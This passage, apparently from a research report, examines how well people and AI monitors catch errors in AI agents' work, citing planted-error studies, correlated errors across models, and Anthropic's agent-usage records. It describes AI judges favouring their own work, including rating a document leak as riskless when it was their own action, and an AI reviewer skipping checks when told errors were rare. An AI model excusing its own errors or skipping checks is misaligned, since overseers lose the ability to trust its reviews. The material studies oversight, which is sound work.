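Suppose the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong but she thinks it gets only 1% wrong. She then spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but more errors get past her, so she loses more than 30 minutes per draft overall. Researchers who measured only her working time would conclude that trusting the AI had made her more productive.

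Lijo has tested this on an AI reviewer, but not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs in which he had planted errors. Its instructions counted each figure it looked up as 3 minutes of work and each error it missed as a loss of 10 hours. When it knew that 30% of the briefs were wrong, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it usually checked nothing, and 9 of 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of expected losses. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped.

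He also had the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 draft briefs for Sonnet to check, and compared this with Sonnet writing them alone. Neither method let through any errors, but drafting and checking cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the whole task, and took 3.2 times as long. This was a small test of an easy job, though, and Haiku's drafts contained no errors for Sonnet to find.

### Tasks that nobody would have done by hand

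Timing the same task with and without AI assumes that someone would have done it even without AI. In METR's follow-up, some developers said they now chose different kinds of tasks that suited agents. In a separate note, METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the gain in the value of their work.

Suppose the bookkeeper used to spend four hours a day on reconciliation and four on phone calls. An agent cuts her time on reconciliation to one hour, including supervision. She uses the three hours saved to have the agent produce three analyses of supplier prices, each of which would take her ten hours by hand. Her old tasks now take five hours instead of eight, a 1.6-fold gain. Her new set of tasks takes eight hours instead of the 38 it would take by hand, a nearly fivefold gain. If her old work is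 worth $60 an hour and each analysis is worth $80, the value of her day rises from $480 to $720, a 1.5-fold gain.

The fivefold gain is the most impressive figure but the least useful for deciding what to delegate. It counts ten hours saved on each analysis, although nobody would have paid her $600 for one worth $80. The agent does make the analyses worthwhile, because each now takes an hour of her time, or $60. But if checking one properly took another half hour, the analysis would cost $90 and she would do better not to do it.

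## Experiments on how well people check other people and AI

Whether another half hour of checking is worthwhile depends on how many errors it would find. Most of the calculations for the bookkeeper used a detection rate, d, of 80%. In experiments with planted errors, people usually catch a much smaller share. Adding a second person doesn't always help, and it can do harm if both people profit from the same lie.

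### Dual control in the laboratory

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested the four-eyes principle on 192 participants in Munich. Anti-corruption bodies had long recommended the principle, but Schickora found no earlier evidence that it works. In the experiment, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, which tripled before reaching the official. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or do the briber a favour that earned the briber 16 units and cost the official 4. Each favour also took 24 units from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds.

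In some groups, two officials had to decide together, and the deal failed if they still disagreed after a minute of online chat. More deals succeeded with two officials than with one, even though either of the two could block a deal. With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded, compared with 42% when two officials split the bribe and 47% when each received the full amount.

Schickora's explanation is that bribery needs trust. A lone official is tempted to keep the money and do nothing in return, and then the bribes stop. Pairs were better at working out that returning the favour paid more in the long run. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found, in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in paying and in taking bribes.

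In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the briber instead. This made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) provides the clearest evidence on what makes a second person useful. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but the pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time, and half of the B players reported a match in all twenty rounds. People who made both rolls alone reported matches 55% of the time.

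When B earned a flat €1 a round regardless of the result, matches fell to about 41%, and the cost to the experimenters fell from €8.56 a round to €2.80. This supports the ordinary practice of paying a checker a salary with no share in what she approves. But some B players still lied just to benefit A, and 41% is about two and a half times the honest rate.

Both experiments tested deliberate cheating by partners who stayed together and shared the gain, as in the theory of collusion. The results don't show how well a second person catches honest mistakes.

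Supervisors can also lose some goodwill by checking people's work. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023), people could cheat for money, and a leader could check their reports. They considered leaders who checked less often more moral and trustworthy. Somebody who checks an AI agent doesn't have to worry about offending it. She can't gain a bribe by approving its work either, but she still has a motive to approve it, because she can then stop checking.

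### How many of an AI's errors people catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the bookkeeper's situation. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They noticed at least four more but failed to fix them, which brings the share they noticed to about 45%.

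The rate varied by task, from 8% to 75%. The easiest defect to catch, at 75%, was in a billing task where the agent had to total a member's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. This task is the most like reconciling invoices, so 75% may be a better guide for the bookkeeper than 39%. But each task had only about twelve attempts with a hidden defect.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from an agent that searches the web. Half of the answers were wrong. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with the agent's standard display. They could use a browser freely, and many checked the answers by doing the task themselves, which is thorough but leaves little reason to delegate.

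Doctors did worse when checking AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, although 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

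*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Twelve suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was right.

| Work checked | Checkers | Share of outputs with a hidden error | Errors caught |
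|---|---|---|---|
| Code from an agent | 36 people who knew Python | 1 in 3 | 39% |
| Answers from a web-searching agent | 12 technology employees | 1 in 2 | 54% |
| Drafted replies to patients | 20 doctors | 4 in 18 | About 25–35% |
| Suggested mammogram ratings | 27 radiologists | 12 in 50 | 20–46%, by experience |

These experimenters chose errors that looked plausible, so the rates don't apply to obvious ones. Reviewers did better in other medical studies. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers have a strong reason to read carefully when most drafts are wrong.

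*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists identified most of the AI's fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had its help. The cardiologists reported significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's responses, but that figure would exclude any they missed.

People can also get better results with AI while missing many of its errors. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A low d therefore doesn't by itself rule out using AI, but it makes it risky to rely on review to bring a weak AI's work up to human standard.

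Few of these studies compared the time spent reviewing with the time it would take to do the work by hand. *For the record* reports that editing each draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

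### Why people miss errors

In 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did some checking beyond running the required tests. In 23 of these cases, they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, without saying what to look for. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a test that included a refund, but in five of those they didn't recognise that the evidence showed a defect.

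People check less carefully partly because they rely on other checks. One participant assumed that the code was right because the tests had passed. The same can happen under dual control, where two people check the same work. An earlier check justifies checking less carefully only if the person knows what it covered.

Automation bias occurs even when nobody else has checked. The radiologists had the image in front of them and still followed the wrong suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than no advice. The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, which would make d lowest where R is highest.

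Attention also seems to fade quickly after the agent succeeds. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

Errors were common in all of these experiments. If the bookkeeper's agent gets only one batch in twenty wrong, she will usually have seen a long run of good batches before a bad one, and her detection rate could be well below what these experiments measured. To settle the question, experimenters would have to plant the same errors at a rate of 30% for some people and 1% for others.

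Expertise helps, but not enough to make review reliable. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so knowing how to do the task seems to matter more than practice at delegating it.

Programmers' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer good checking takes.

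### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures get worse with use. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions and following a long stream of plans and tool calls. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which she stops paying attention to what she approves. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses the skill she needs to notice a mistake.

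They add that a feedback loop is possible, because developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next model. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review even harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar decline "oversight saturation" and predicts that it will worsen as the number of agents grows.

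Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Experiments support automation bias well. For the difficulty of staying attentive while supervising agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' own accounts. Their evidence on declining skills comes from sustained use of automation and AI in general, and one of the studies they cite measured brain activity in people writing essays. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. They ran no experiment of their own, and the sessions described above were too short to show how people behave by their two-hundredth approval of the week.

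They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. But Dissanayake and colleagues found some adaptation within a single session. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent, and their confidence barely changed.

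Approval rates and review times also look the same whether an overseer checks less because she is worn out or because the agent has become more reliable. In the second case, checking less may be the right decision, as it is in Lijo's model of checking time. To tell the two cases apart, an employer would need to know how many errors she can still find when she tries.

### Checks that find more

Showing the evidence beside each claim is an obvious remedy, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested it in two rounds. The first round compared three ways of summarising an agent's work, each linked to annotated screenshots. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The flowchart probably did worst because people saw a sensible-looking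 process and assumed the result was right. However, the tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty.

They then built the checklist into a full interface and compared it with the standard display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to mean much in a study of 12 people. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants took 230 seconds to spot an error instead of 271, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The interface put a green tick beside any requirement the agent believed it had met, including those it had not, so a quicker check can still depend just as much on the agent's own judgment.

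Choosing more carefully what to check seems more promising than making the procedure longer. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites research showing that a more formal code review took longer without finding more defects. Lijo's AI reviewer could look up only a limited number of figures in each brief. When it chose one figure to look up, it caught 32% of the planted errors, compared with 15% when the figure was chosen at random. It caught 48% with three lookups and all of the errors with nine. People may not choose as well, but the programmers' second round suggests that they can learn to.

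An AI can also choose which cases a person reviews. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food-aid payments, using assumed rates rather than real reviewers. If the AI flags every error of the kinds it can detect, 21 jurisdictions meet their target when only the flagged cases are reviewed, and 27 do when ordinary review of other cases is added. With a less sensitive AI, the numbers fall to 17 and 25. Reviewing some unflagged cases can catch the kinds of error that even a perfect detector would miss because it wasn't built to find them.

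Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. An employer can count how many the overseer catches and give her a break or retraining if the number drops. Canaries also make errors less rare, which may keep her alert. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues planted bugs in AI-written code for 917 programming students, who said the exercise was useful practice and made them more careful. But the software showed them that a test had failed, so the study measured how they repaired bugs, not whether they would have noticed them. Planted errors have been shown to work for measuring detection, but no one has tested whether they improve it over months of work.

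### The bookkeeper's detection rate

With $5,000 at stake, the bookkeeper's reconciliation cost an average of $110 by hand. If her agent is still right 95% of the time, the cost of delegating it varies widely depending on which of the measured detection rates applies.

| Detection rate | Source | Average cost of delegating | Loss per error at which delegating stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumed earlier | $74 | About $94,000 |
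| 75% | Billing task | $87 | About $13,000 |
| 54% | Web-searching agent | $138 | About $2,900 |
| 39% | All coding tasks | $175 | About $1,900 |

At 39%, she should do the reconciliation herself. If she did delegate it, the $15 review would be well worth doing, because delegating without review would cost $255. But an employer who considered only whether the review pays for itself would keep reviewing and still lose $65 on every job he delegated.

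She needs to catch about 65% of the agent's errors to break even. If she spent twice as long on review, she would need to catch about 72%, so a slower check is worthwhile only if it finds many more errors. She could measure her catch rate by having a colleague plant errors in old batches, but she would need a fair number of them. If she caught 13 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so she still wouldn't know whether to delegate.

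## Experiments on AI models that check work by the same model

If the bookkeeper catches too few errors, she can have a second AI model check the agent's work. This helps only to the extent that the second model and the agent make different mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems ran several separately written versions of a program and compared their answers. This method, called N-version programming, assumes that the versions fail independently.

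### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

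Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the errors left for a second checker after the automatic tests are the ones she is most likely to make too.

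Knight and Leveson's programs were short and all solved one problem, and proponents of N-version programming attacked the study so persistently that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reported 61 faults across 20 programs. Less than 12% of the faults were correlated, and most of the shared ones were trivial. The amount of shared error evidently depends on the task. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one. Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the idea.

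### How often models are wrong together

Gradient Institute cites a finding from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) that when two models both answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure covers 71 models on questions with three wrong options each, where guessing among the wrong options would give 33% agreement. For 349 models on a harder set of questions, most with ten options, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

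A monitor that works out the answer itself and compares it with the agent's will approve a wrong answer only if it gets the same question wrong and gives the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured the second condition. The first depends on the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 if both are always wrong on the same questions.

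*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were when each model picked the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In a wider comparison of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same developer.

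Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgments from smaller open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, count as 3.5 independent ones.

If an agent and its monitor each got 5% of payment decisions wrong, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the monitor would miss about 58% of the agent's errors. That is almost exactly the rate assumed earlier for a monitor built on the same model, even though these three models come from different developers. The correlation would have to fall to about 0.18 before the firm in that example could drop its human review. This is a rough guide, because each judge made only about thirty mistakes and choosing between two answers differs from approving payments.

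Changing the model removes some shared error. When small models estimated numerical quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two different models. People seem to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All these correlations are based on the size of numerical errors, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.56.

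Adding more models helps less than the pairwise figures suggest. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. He concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one. That conclusion is about choosing an answer, and checking one is easier. If two models give different wrong answers, no vote between them will produce the right one, but the bookkeeper can still see that they disagree and check the work.

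### Why AI judges favour answers like their own

An AI judge also tends to approve of models that resemble it. To show this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

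similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gave to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked. They also found that models'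 mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Even without favouritism, a judge will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues describe this mechanism when they explain why judges overrate models weaker than themselves.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the practical effect in 37 open-weight models. Its "verifier gain" is the share of right answers among those the checker accepts, minus the share among all answers. If 60% of all answers and 75% of accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

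One reason may be that the stronger models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions but only 1–2% of those from two older families, so a separate check by the same model may mostly repeat its earlier checks. Checking also helped more in maths and logic than in factual recall, where recognising a wrong answer takes the same knowledge as giving the right one. A monitor can add up the bookkeeper's invoice totals again, but it is less likely to know whether a price is normal for that supplier.

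### The same action in two conversations

So far the checker has seen only the work, with no sign of who did it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested what changes when the work appears in the conversation as the model's own. They asked ten models to rate work presented in three ways:

- **Fresh:** the work appears in a new conversation, as something the user supplied.
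- **Previous turn:** the work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

Some of the work consisted of fixes for real software bugs. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked, so Khullar and colleagues could measure how often a working fix was rated above a faulty one. The ratings put 99% of such pairs in the right order with the fresh presentation, 92% with the previous turn and 89% with the same turn. The drop came mostly from faulty fixes, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

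Other tests produced larger shifts. In one, models had written insecure code because of hidden comments, and a model was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common. Letting a model reason at greater length made no consistent difference.

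Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's code. The bias was strongest when the rater and author were the same model and often disappeared when they were different. When the team put another model's fix into the rater's previous turn, as though the rater had written it, the ratings again got 99% of the pairs right. But some models underrated the risk of computer actions they had not taken, and seven of the ten models were on average harsher on essays by others when those essays were presented as their own.

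In a fresh conversation, telling a model who had written the code had little effect. Its average ratings mostly stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Khullar and colleagues suggest that an earlier reply acts as a commitment, because developers train models to behave consistently through a conversation. A label in a fresh conversation creates no such commitment. Another model's code in the same position mostly didn't produce the same bias, so the position in the conversation can't be the whole explanation. The model's own text must contribute something, perhaps because the model can recognise it, but the mechanism is unknown. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) does report an effect from labels, so they may matter more for other tasks.

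This can look like collusion, but it appeared in models that Khullar and colleagues consider very unlikely to be scheming. It also misleads anyone who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples. A firm that tested its monitor on errors planted by staff, or on another model's work, would measure the 99% but get about 90% in use.

### What a fresh conversation costs

Asking a model to check work in the same conversation has the advantage of reusing computation. As a language model reads, the system stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, and can reuse them when answering a follow-up question. A monitor in a new conversation has to process its material from the beginning. Khullar and colleagues mention this saving but don't estimate its size.

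How much a monitor saves by staying in the same conversation depends on what it needs to read. According to *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a working session often exceeds 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the finished product typically has 5,000 or fewer. If stored tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, rereading a 50,000-token session would cost the same as reading a 5,000-token product in a fresh conversation. A fresh conversation may therefore cost nothing extra when the monitor checks only the finished work. Staying in the same conversation saves money when the monitor needs the full record, for instance to see whether the agent opened the delivery notes.

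### What each kind of check catches

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also includes the closest thing to a direct comparison of the options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then inserted five errors into each piece, in separate sessions. Song compared how many of the 150 errors different reviewers found. The rates for people are from the previous section and were measured on different tasks.

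| Check | Errors caught | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, one review | 28% | Not given; reuses computation |
| Same conversation, second review | 23% | Not given; reuses computation |
| Fresh copy | 27% | Not given; reads only the product |
| Different model, lightweight (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 20–24% | Not given |
| Different model, top-tier (GPT-5.4) | 38–40% | Not given |
| Two fresh copies | 30–43% | Two reviews |
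| Fresh copy and GPT-5.4 | 45–57% | Two reviews |
| A person | 39% (code), 54% (web answers) | About 6–11 minutes per coding task, including repairs |

The fresh copy did no better than a single review in the same conversation, which seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues. The results probably differ because the errors were planted. Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly when a model rates what it has just produced, and these errors were not in the text that the model originally wrote. Planted errors also exclude the mistakes a copy is most likely to miss, because a model can't deliberately insert a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one. The fresh copy's 27% may therefore be too high for the errors an agent makes unintentionally.

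A second fresh copy of the same model added little. In the first run, one copy found 56 errors and a second brought the total to 64, while adding GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so part of GPT-5.4's advantage may come from being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model, found fewer errors than the copy did.

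Song used a program to match findings to planted errors and did not check its matches by hand. The program may have undercounted the fresh copy's findings, because many of that copy's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean. Newer models also find more errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a single pass by GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors planted in research papers, and a more structured procedure added 11.8 points. Two other elaborate review systems did worse than a single pass, so extra computation doesn't guarantee a better check.

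The price column is mostly empty because Song recorded token counts for only four of his ten set-ups. In Lijo's small test, having one model draft and another check cost 2.2 times as much as having the better model do the whole task. But the main expense is probably the time a person spends reviewing the points the checker raises. For each piece, Song's fresh copy raised an average of 3.1 points that matched no planted error. Some may have been real faults, but the bookkeeper would have to look at them all, which at two minutes each would cost about $6 of her time.

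A better check is worth more when errors cost more. If an error costs $5,000 and the agent fails 5% of the time, each extra percentage point of errors caught saves the bookkeeper about $2.45 per job. Replacing the second copy with GPT-5.4 raised the best result by 14 points, which would save her about $34 per job, far more than any plausible difference in fees. If an error cost only $100, the same improvement would save her about 27 cents, and she would need to know the difference in fees to decide whether to switch.

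On these figures, the best pair of AI reviewers caught about as many errors as a person did. But none of these experiments had people and models check the same work, so they can't show whether a person catches the errors that the models miss. The answer determines whether a person should still review work that a monitor has passed.

### Long agent runs

The models in Khullar and colleagues' experiments rated a single fix or action, and those in Song's reviewed short documents. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions, and its system may summarise the older ones to save space. Khullar and colleagues did not test agents under these conditions. The bias could be stronger in a long run because the model has more earlier decisions to stay consistent with. It could also be weaker, because a summary replaces some of the model's original wording, and in their tests the bias sometimes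 weakened after longer reasoning.

A fresh copy may also inherit the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly decides in its first hour that two suppliers are the same company, that mistake ends up in its notes, the ledger and every later match. A monitor that reads those files starts from the same false premise, whichever model it uses. Studies of correlated errors can't measure this effect because they use separate questions, so a mistake on one doesn't lead to a mistake on the next.

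Another gap is that the newest model in the self-attribution experiment was GPT-5, from August 2025, and agents have since taken on far longer tasks. A firm could test its own agent by having the same model rate finished runs twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one, and having a person check a sample. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show how many more errors the model misses with the cheaper check, in the original conversation. The person's check would show how many errors in the sample both ratings missed.

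## Workplace records and surveys of time spent supervising agents

Companies that use agents heavily already have some easily gathered evidence, because their systems log when each agent ran, how much it wrote and how long it waited for an answer. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an unusually detailed set of such records about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines agent logs with output counts, calendars, hiring records, a staff survey and 17 interviews. It presents the company as a possible leading indicator for other employers. Anthropic also sells agents, and it released totals and charts without the raw data, so outsiders cannot redo the calculations.

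### Six agent hours for every hour of work

By August, the agents that employees personally started and steered were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, so a researcher who spent the whole workday watching agents would have about three minutes for each hour of agent work. The company-wide ratio is close to the ratio among OpenAI's researchers, though the two companies may count differently.

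*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, explains how agent hours and employee hours are counted. Agent hours include the time a model spends generating text and the time its tools spend running. When an agent splits a job among subagents, their hours add up, so five subagents working in parallel for an hour count as five hours. Employee hours are headcount times 40 a week. If staff actually worked 60 hours a week, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours would be 4 to 1. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and may include shorter ones.

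It also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, which makes the total too low. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the combined hours of both kinds of agent first exceeded employee hours in March. Five months later, the hours of interactive agents alone had reached six times employee hours.

How long an agent runs does not directly determine how long its work takes to review. An agent that runs tests for six hours and reports one number leaves its user less to check than one that drafts a contract in four minutes.

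### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues came closer to measuring R by estimating how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They multiplied the output tokens of interactive sessions by 0.75 to get a word count and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. By this estimate, non-technical staff would need about half the working week. Hochstein (2026), a writer on software and complex systems, gives the figures by department in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

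| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last row works out at about 6.4 million words per person per week. As Hochstein points out, a week has only 168 hours.

Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is code, commands or intermediate working, and one good test can replace reading thousands of lines. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading prose, and checking is slower. An accountant who skipped nine-tenths of her agents' output could read the rest in 4.3 hours a week. If she compared that tenth with the source documents, at a quarter of her reading speed, she would need 17 hours. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on R, but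 it does rule out requiring finance staff to read everything their agents produce.

### Idle agents and busy people

In one study, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that human attention is now the bottleneck. The article's headline, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of the job.

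Agents can be idle 80% of the time with little waste, unlike machine tools, because a waiting agent uses almost no computing. Suppose an agent works on a job for ten minutes, and the bookkeeper then needs ten minutes to check the result and start the next job. With one agent, she finishes three jobs an hour and the agent is idle half the time. With two agents, she finishes six, because one works while she checks the other's result. With five agents, she still finishes six, because checking and starting jobs already takes all her time. Each agent then works ten minutes out of every fifty, so the idle rate is 80%. The three extra agents take up some screen space but don't reduce her output.

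Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It sometimes does. If a supplier offers 2% off a $4,800 invoice for prompt payment and the agent's question goes unseen in a browser tab until the deadline passes, the business loses $96. Idle time matters only when it delays the work. A firm that tried to reduce the idle rate for its own sake would have its staff interrupting their work all day to answer questions that could easily have waited.

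Agents also wait when no person is delaying them. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built 11 features for his phone app in 14.6 hours. A second agent acted as manager, approving each plan and merging each finished feature, and two AI reviewers from different developers checked every change. The model was working for only 26% of the time. The remaining 74% includes builds and tests, which Anthropic counts as agent work, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's 80%. After Blahunka made a few changes, his next run produced twice as many features. This is one night on one app, but it suggests that slow tests cause some of the delay people blame on slow reviewers.

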